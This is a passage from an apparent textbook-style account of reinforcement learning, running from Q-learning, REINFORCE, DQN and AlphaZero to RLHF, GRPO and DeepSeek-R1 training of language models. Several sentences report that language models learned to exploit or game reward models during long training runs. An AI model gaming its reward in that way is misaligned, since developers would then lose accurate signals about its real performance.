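In the Low and High example, the exact values with γ = 0.9 are 18 for climbing from Low, 17.2 for taking once in Low and 20 for taking in High. Suppose a Q-learner starts in Low with α = 0.5 and every estimate at 0. If its first action is "take", the estimate for "take" in Low becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5.

A learner that never explores now compares 0.5 for taking with 0 for climbing, so it takes again. The estimate rises to 0.975 and then gradually approaches 10, the value of always taking in Low. Its prediction errors shrink towards zero, yet it earns half the reward it could get. If it had broken the initial tie by climbing, it would have reached High and stayed there.

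Even if the learner explores, its first climb leaves the estimate for climbing at 0, because the climb brings no reward and leads to a state whose estimate is still 0. Before this estimate can rise, the learner must choose to take in High, then climb again from Low. No action leads from High back to Low, so someone has to put the learner back in Low. Q-learning permits this because one experience need not begin where the last one ended.

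Suppose that in each round the learner takes once in Low, climbs once and takes once in High. Its estimates after various rounds are:

| Round | Low, take | Low, climb | High, take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.59 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 6.03 | 8.03 |
| 50 | 15.66 | 16.46 | 18.46 |
| 100 | 17.08 | 17.88 | 19.88 |

The estimate for climbing overtakes the estimate for taking in round 5, when all three estimates are still far too low. To act well, the agent only needs the estimates to be in the right order.

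### When the estimates are sure to become correct

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that the estimates converge. Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, noticed that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1, and the two men published a corrected proof. In *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), the theorem covers a finite MDP with γ below 1 and has four conditions:

- The agent keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state.
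- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the successive values of α lie below 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition lets the steps add up to any distance but makes them shrink fast enough for the effects of luck to disappear. Setting α to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for successive visits satisfies it. A fixed α of 0.5 violates it, but this does no harm in Low and High, where nothing is random. If a reward were 0 or 2 with equal probability, and nothing followed it, an estimate with α = 0.5 would keep fluctuating around the correct value of 1, typically missing it by about 0.6.

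The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one of the agent's experiences, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting estimates on the bottom card. A player who wants to take action a in state s searches down from the top for a card that records a in s, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, the value used for that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records, and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate and stops.

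The best possible score in this game always equals the current Q estimate. Adding a new card gives a chance α of the new reward plus the best discounted score from the remaining deck, and a chance 1 − α of the old score. The Q update computes the same weighted average. Watkins and Dayan show that as the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real process, so the best scores in the game must approach the true optimal values.

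The theorem does not guarantee any particular speed. Starting from 0, with the shrinking steps above, the estimate for High needs about 1,500 visits to reach 10 and about 1.5 million to reach 15. With α fixed at 0.5, it needs 14 visits to reach 10 and 28 to reach 15.

It also doesn't specify how the agent should explore. In an example Watkins uses for teaching, an agent must find a target in a grid of 500 by 500 squares. Values spread slowly outward from the target, and the agent falls into "path habits", routes it keeps using although better ones exist. Starting with high estimates fixes this in a small grid, but in a large one the agent would spend far too long trying everything. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is in a sense only "half an algorithm", with control of exploration as the other half.

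### Adjusting the policy directly

An agent can also learn to act without estimating the value of any action. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a set of weights, and changes the weights to increase its expected reward. It needs the gradient, which is the rate at which expected reward changes with each weight. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed how to estimate the gradient from one action and one reward.

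Let π(a) be the probability of action a, r(a) its average reward and w one of the weights. The expected reward is Σ π(a) r(a), so its gradient is

Σ r(a) × dπ(a)/dw.

The agent cannot compute this sum, because it finds out the reward only for the action it took. But the derivative of ln π(a) is dπ(a)/dw divided by π(a), so the same gradient equals

Σ π(a) × r(a) × d ln π(a)/dw.

This is an average over actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and multiplying the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of its action. This estimate is unbiased, so if the agent changes w in proportion to it, the average change is proportional to the true gradient. Dividing by π(a) gives unlikely actions larger corrections, which compensates for how rarely the agent tries them.

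Suppose a commuter chooses between a train that always gets her in 5 minutes early and a bicycle that always gets her in 4 minutes early, and her reward is the number of minutes. She takes the train with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.5 when w = 0. At that point, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for the train and −p = −0.5 for the bicycle. Before scaling by α, a train ride raises w by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and a bicycle ride lowers it by 4 × 0.5 = 2. The average change is 0.25, which is the true gradient of the expected reward, but the bicycle rides, half of the total, move w in the wrong direction.

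Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. With a baseline of 4.5, the train gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bicycle gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every ride now pushes w towards the train by the correct amount. The baseline does not change the average update, provided it does not depend on the current action. This is because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0. An average of past rewards is a common choice of baseline.

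Williams called these methods REINFORCE, which stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". He showed that they include the older rule of learning only from success. Like that rule, they can get stuck on the worse action if they use no baseline and all rewards are positive.

For a task with many steps and a single reward at the end, Williams's method adds up the log-probability gradients of all the actions and multiplies the total by that reward. The estimate is still unbiased, but every action in the episode gets equal credit. Williams reported that the method was generally slow, this version especially so, and that both could settle on a policy that is better only than its close neighbours. Researchers have since improved the method, and they use algorithms derived from it to train language models.

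### Values, policies or both

Learning values suits tasks where there are few actions and experience is hard to collect. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn from old records or from another agent's behaviour, whereas plain REINFORCE needs fresh actions from the current policy, because the averaging works only if each action is sampled with the probability π assigns it.

Adjusting the policy directly suits tasks with continuous actions. If each of a robot arm's seven joints has ten settings, the arm has 10 million possible actions at every step, and a Q-learner would have to find the one with the highest value. Williams's method can instead learn the mean and spread of a bell curve for each joint and draw the joint's setting from that curve. The spread determines how much the agent explores, so the agent learns this from rewards too. Direct methods can also learn a deliberately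 random policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an observant opponent can beat any fixed choice, so the safe policy is to pick each option a third of the time.

Actor-critic methods learn both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and they are a natural choice when episodes are long or actions are continuous. As with the pole balancer, the actor gets feedback before the episode ends, and the critic's value estimate also serves as a baseline. But wrong value estimates can push the policy in the wrong direction, and the builder has to coordinate two learning processes.

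### From tables to networks

A table fails on large problems because the agent has to learn every entry separately, as BOXES did. If its input is four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰ possible inputs, so the agent will hardly ever see the same one twice.

Function approximation instead computes each value from a limited number of weights, usually in a neural network. After each experience, the agent adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to its target, which also changes its estimates for similar states. This can help the agent respond sensibly to states it has never met, but it can also make accurate estimates worse. Watkins had shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

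*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the danger using a classic example with a single weight, w. State 1 has the estimate w and leads to state 2, which has the estimate 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w = 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the agent updates only state 1. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w rises to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for state 2, and therefore the next target. Every update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates it is about 2,200.

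In the full example, state 2 usually leads back to itself, so an agent that learned from its own path would update state 2 many times for each update of state 1. Each update of state 2 would multiply w by 0.96, and three of them would more than cancel one update of state 1.

This failure comes from combining function approximation, off-policy learning, and bootstrapping (using one estimate as the target for another), which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Removing any one of the three solves the problem here. With a table, updating the value of state 1 would not change the value of state 2. With on-policy learning, the updates of state 2 would reduce w. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, 0.

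### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, showed how much a network could learn without off-policy training, one part of the triad. It learned on-policy, from games it played against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that the dice allow several hundred continuations at each turn, too many for deep search, and that the game's roughly 10²⁰ positions were too many to store in a table.

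The network received the position of the pieces and estimated each side's chances of a normal win and a double win. At each turn, the program scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. It then corrected its earlier estimates with the TD rule and eligibility traces, and used the final result to correct the last estimate. The weights started random, so the first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

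In a few thousand games, TD-Gammon learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. The best version without built-in knowledge of strategy had 40 hidden units (the network's internal processing elements) and played 200,000 games. It roughly equalled Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games by supervised learning. At 55 moves a game, its training covered about 11 million positions, or one in ten trillion of those possible.

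Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, such as the strength of a blockade, to TD-Gammon, so the versions that played the world's best players relied partly on human knowledge. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.0, which looked two moves ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie after 40 games. Forty games are too few to rank two players so close in strength, but experts changed their own play after studying the program. For 30 years, they had played certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving a back piece instead, and the old move almost disappeared from tournaments.

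TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, although good play needs finer distinctions. Tesauro argued that the network still ranked moves correctly because the moves available at one turn lead to similar positions, so it made nearly the same error on each.

The dice also helped the program learn. They put it in varied positions without deliberate exploration, made the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, and helped ensure that even randomly played games ended. Tesauro warned that games without dice, such as chess and Go, would lack these advantages.

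### The Atari network

In 2013 a team at DeepMind, a company in London, combined Q-learning with a deep network, which has several layers between input and output. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes tests of this method on seven Atari 2600 video games. In 2015 the team published a fuller version, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Nature* as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings for all of them.

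The network received the last four screens so that it could detect motion, with each screen shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three layers picked out patterns in the images, a fourth combined them, and the output was a Q value for each of the 4 to 18 possible actions. The agent explored with the ε-greedy method, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

DQN had all three parts of the deadly triad, so Mnih and colleagues added two safeguards, experience replay and a target network. With experience replay, the agent stored its last million experiences and learned from random samples of them, which broke up runs of nearly identical screens and let it use each experience several times. The target network was an older copy of the network that supplied the targets and changed only at intervals, so that raising an estimate did not immediately raise its own target. In *From Pixels to Actions*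 (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance fell severely without replay.

DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it scored more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score, with random play counted as zero. If random play scored 100 and the tester 1,100, for example, an agent would need more than 850. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would destroy the bricks from behind. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must carry out a long series of actions before scoring, it scored little better than random play.

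The claim of human-level play needs qualifying because the human tester had about two hours of practice per game, while the agent had about 38 days of play. During training, the team counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work on every game, but it meant the agent couldn't distinguish small rewards from large ones.

### How often the learning goes wrong

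That change to the rewards gives a simple test for false value estimates. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any estimate above 100 must be wrong. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each, and recorded how often an estimate exceeded 100.

With plain Q-learning and no target network, 61 per cent of runs produced impossible values. Estimates often exceeded a million before coming back down, and none grew without bound. Using ten actual rewards instead of one before relying on an estimate cut the share of Q-learning runs with impossible values from 94 to 21 per cent. Larger networks produced impossible values more often but tended to play better.

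The maximum in the update caused part of the trouble. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another, so an action that looks good by luck in one set has no advantage in the other. In the version with a target network, only about 10 per cent of runs gave impossible values.

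Impossible value estimates usually went with poor scores, although some runs with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well because the actions were still ranked roughly correctly. The results are reassuring about the usual designs for Atari games but do not prove them safe. Wang and Ueda show in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) that DQN can diverge and stop working in realistic settings. It therefore helps to plot the largest estimate alongside the score and compare that estimate with the highest return the task allows.

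### AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and does not use dice. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2016, began with supervised learning. A network trained on about 30 million positions from human games learned to predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. The team then used REINFORCE to train a copy of the network through self-play, until the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

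A separate network learned to predict the winner from a position. The team first trained it on every position from human games, but it memorised the games. Its squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so they provide much less information than the same number of positions from different games. When the team instead trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, both errors were about 0.23.

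During play, AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line at a time. The search favours moves with good average results so far and adds a bonus for moves that it has rarely tried but to which the policy network gives a high probability, much like an upper confidence bound. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

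In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. A single network produced both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. Training moved the probabilities towards the share of simulations the search spent on each move, and the prediction towards the actual result. For example, if the network gave a move a probability of 20 per cent but the search spent 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training moved the probability towards 60 per cent. The improved network made the next search stronger. This resembles Howard's policy iteration, with search improving the policy and self-play measuring its value, but without the guarantee that every round helps. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

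AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using some 5,000 specialised processors, and overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after about four hours. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Samuel's program had also learned from self-play and look-ahead, but AlphaZero based its values on the results of games and did not need a list of measures from its author.

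### Learning without the rules

AlphaZero could search ahead because its builders gave it the exact rules. Outside board games, an agent usually has to learn what its actions do. Danijar Hafner and colleagues described one such agent, Dreamer, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in Nature in April 2025. Dreamer learns a model of its environment and trains an actor and a critic on sequences that the model generates. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

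Their hardest test was to find a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*, where the player must first gather wood, make tools and mine iron in a new landscape each time. An earlier system from OpenAI had learned the necessary skills from about 70,000 hours of video of people playing. Dreamer found diamonds without human examples. The researchers did help it by giving a reward of 1 for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond and by making blocks break faster than in the normal game. If only the diamond had earned a reward, an agent that began by acting at random would almost never have received any reward.

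## Supplying the reward when training language models

A program that chose words at random would earn rewards even less often than a *Minecraft* player acting at random finds diamonds. Language models start from a much better position because developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of human text. This stage, called pretraining, is supervised learning, because the text supplies the correct next token. Reinforcement learning then changes how likely the model is to give each possible answer.

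### A language model as an agent

The terms used so far carry over to a language model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the usual mapping:

- The state is the user's prompt plus everything the model has written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
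- The next state is the old text with the new token added.
- The reward is usually 0 until the answer ends, and then a single number for the whole answer.

One can also treat the whole answer as one action. The task then has a single step and becomes a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the learner sees a description of the situation, here the prompt, before it chooses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the learner has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens to choose from.

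Much of the theory of MDPs is not needed in this setting, because the action fully determines the next state. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) calls this setup a degenerate MDP and argues that the usual training method amounts to supervised learning on the model's own answers, filtered by whether they were right. The paper describes the structure accurately, but a bandit problem is still a reinforcement learning problem, since the learner finds out only how good its own attempts were. The MDP framework also fits better when a model uses tools or talks to a person, because the state then includes program output and human replies, which the model does not control.

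### Rewards learned from comparisons

No program can check whether a summary is helpful or a reply is polite. People can judge this, but they find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one consistently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a reward.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. In 2022 OpenAI used the approach to train a language model called InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for supervised training, then ranked sets of four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion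 weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The comparisons train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A common rule for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73 per cent. If people actually choose A nine times in ten, training widens the gap between the scores towards ln 9, or about 2.2. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human judgements.

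The language model then learns to maximise

expected reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives. The penalty keeps the text fluent and keeps the model near the kind of answers that the comparisons covered, where the reward model is most reliable.

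The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. Its final probability depends on β and on where it started:

| β | Starting at 10% | Starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |

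An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. In practice, a rare answer may also go unreinforced, because training can reinforce it only after the model produces it.

### Rewards from an automatic check

When a language model does a sum or writes a computer program, an automatic check can replace the human judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, which write out many steps of working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-documented early example of such a model.

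DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no human examples of reasoning. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against test cases. The other was for following a format that placed the reasoning between two markers. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a reward model for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

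At each training step, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, which came to about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and taking its most common answer over several attempts raised this to 86.7 per cent. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and it began to check its own work, often after writing "wait".

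DeepSeek presents the longer answers as a sign that the model learned to think for longer. *RL in Name Only?* instead attributes them to the method spreading each answer's credit or blame evenly over its tokens, which gives longer wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but 0.001 in one of 1,000. This probably accounts for some of the growth in length, but padding alone would not have raised accuracy fivefold.

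R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised training on readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered accuracy. It also used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 comparisons. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them risked teaching the model to game them. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but did far better on tests of general helpfulness.

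### One group-normalised update

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like Williams's method, GRPO is a policy gradient method with a baseline, but its baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

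- Each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets a weight of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these weights. The weights always add up to zero (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, apart from rounding). They also depend on how unusual each result was:

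| Correct answers out of eight | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. With a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, all eight fail 66 per cent of the time. With 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, all of them still fail 44 per cent of the time. A developer can detect this by plotting the share of groups whose rewards are all equal.

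The method gives every token in an answer the same weight, whether or not it helped. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) names this as one of the two basic limits of such training, the other being that a group may contain no correct answer. If a correct answer contains a slip that the model later fixes, the slip gets the same weight of +1.73 as the step that fixed it. Useful steps are separated from the rest only through repetition across answers. Suppose the model checks its result in both correct answers and in three of the six wrong ones. The total weight on checking is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, so the model learns to check more often. A habit that appears in all eight answers gets a total of zero.

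An actor-critic method could in principle assign credit more precisely by predicting the chance of success after every token. DeepSeek gives two reasons for leaving out the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, which greatly increases the memory and computation needed, and it is hard to predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be right.

### What laboratories changed in 2026

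*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trains separate specialists, for example in mathematics and coding, first on examples and then with GRPO. It then combines more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed stage of reinforcement learning it used previously. The combined model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would have given to every possible next token.

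Learning from a specialist model brings back instructive feedback. A reward gives one number per answer, whereas the specialist shows what it would have done at each step. As with a policy gradient, the learner practises in situations its own choices lead to. But the specialists have to be trained first, and they still learn from rewards.

For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek now has the language model itself judge answers against written criteria, instead of training a separate network to score them. Reinforcement learning improves both the model's judging and its answering. According to the report, this method needs only a small set of human judgements. There is reason for caution about how independent the scores are, because the same network gives and receives some of the rewards.

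Even small details of the training process can change what earns a reward. DeepSeek's computers sometimes have to interrupt an unfinished answer. If the model restarted these answers from scratch, the training sample would contain too many short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from there.

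Other laboratories reward whole working sessions. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a session may include many model replies, tool calls and program outputs, and a checker scores only the completed session. GRPO weights each session by comparing its score with those of other sessions on the same task, and applies that weight to every part the model wrote. In sessions that scored above the group's average, the developers also multiply the weight of individual parts by a number between −1 and 1. A bad step in one of these sessions can therefore lose its credit or count against the model, but a good step in a below-average session is still penalised in full.

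### How much a pass or fail can teach

Turing's argument that a teacher's signals limit what a pupil can learn from them applies directly to these checks. If a model passes with probability p, each result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer whose two outcomes are equally likely. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, this is 1 bit. At 5 per cent it is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits, because a failure was nearly certain anyway. At 0.1 per cent it is only 0.011 bits. Questions that the model passes about half the time therefore teach it most.

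Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that, allowing one bit per answer, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. For answers thousands of tokens long, the company estimates that reinforcement learning takes in about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the gap per hour of training is between 1,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

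Ord also estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token of pretraining text. The model behind R1-Zero was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by that estimate pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, roughly 8 million times as many as the rewards did.

Yet the few bits have large effects. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised training 84 per cent.

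Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details unrelated to correctness, such as its wording, and a supervised learner has to fit them all. A reward carries little information, but all of it concerns success. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more speculative argument. It notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than a policy gradient, although imitation gives a target for every token. The claim that imitation and policy gradients are the same can therefore hold only if the imitation includes wrong answers with a negative weight.

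The result for 13 numbers should be discounted somewhat. In a second set of tests by Morris and colleagues, the same untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on the same kind of problems, so part of the first gain may come from how the tests asked for answers. The supervised learner also studied solutions that the model had not written, so the comparison changes two things at once. Still, training 13 numbers raised the average on six mathematics tests in the second set from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, while training every weight raised it to 55.2 per cent.

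It is less clear whether more of this training will keep improving models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord drew on OpenAI's published results to compare two uses of computing power, reward training and letting the finished model write longer answers. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time took 10,000 times more in training. Such increases were feasible while developers were starting from very little, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reward training are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Both points are fair, because Ord's ratio describes one company's early reasoning models and a better training method could change it.

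### What pretraining has to supply

Reward training cannot start until the model sometimes succeeds. Clay and colleagues measured this with a deliberately simple task. They rewarded each of several models only if its answer contained the whole of a particular fourteen-word line from a film. A program that picked each word at random from 100,000 would succeed once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

| Model | Before reward training | After reward training |
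|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst because it never produced the line. After supervised training had raised its probability of producing it to 42.8 per cent, rewards raised that to 100 per cent. The task involves no reasoning, but it isolates the effect of the starting probability well.

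Reasoning ability has a similar source. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore produce plausible solutions for the rewards to select from. If a pretrained model succeeds too rarely, developers can add "mid-training", a further round of prediction on text that resembles the task. Tool use is a typical case, since ordinary web pages contain few examples of it.

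### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reward training. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base models, which had not had reward training, matched and sometimes outperformed them. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt, the averages are 2 and 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solves each problem with a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99 per cent, while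 the trained model still averages 50 per cent because it never solves the second. On this view, training makes solutions the model could already find more likely, and some variety is lost. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that this limit would hold because the problems just out of reach, from which the model has most to learn, produce no correct attempts and so no reward.

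Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that models of the Qwen family got better at mathematics even when they were rewarded at random, regardless of their answers. Clay and colleagues reproduced this, but only by training on a narrow set of mathematics prompts. Random rewards reinforce whatever the model already does most often, which helps if that is usually right. Training with random rewards cut another model's score on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent. Before crediting a reward with an improvement, a developer can check whether random rewards produce the same improvement.

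The pass@k test has its own weakness, because a model with many attempts can succeed by luck. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would produce the right answer to an AIME problem within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time, so one right answer in hundreds of attempts doesn't show that a model can solve the problem. Also, a rise in the success rate from 2 to 90 per cent is as useful as a new ability to anyone who gets only one answer.

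In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied a small Qwen model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent with reward training. They tried to get the same gain from the model without this training by other means.

They first tested sharpening in the strict sense, which makes a model's likely answers even more likely by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling. For example, answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent become about 87, 11 and 2 per cent, so if the third answer is correct, the model will rarely give it. On the AIME problems, sharpening gave no consistent improvement over always picking the most likely next token.

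Next, they let the untrained model write the answer but compared it with the trained model at every token. Where the two models' first choices differed, they used the trained model's token. They did this at about 4 per cent of positions, which recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Starting each answer with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent. When they used the untrained model's first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy stayed at 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent when they used the trained model's.

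Reward training did more than exaggerate the model's existing preferences, since it changed particular decisions that the untrained model would have made differently. But the untrained model could write the other 96 per cent of a successful answer, so it already had most of the necessary skill. The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

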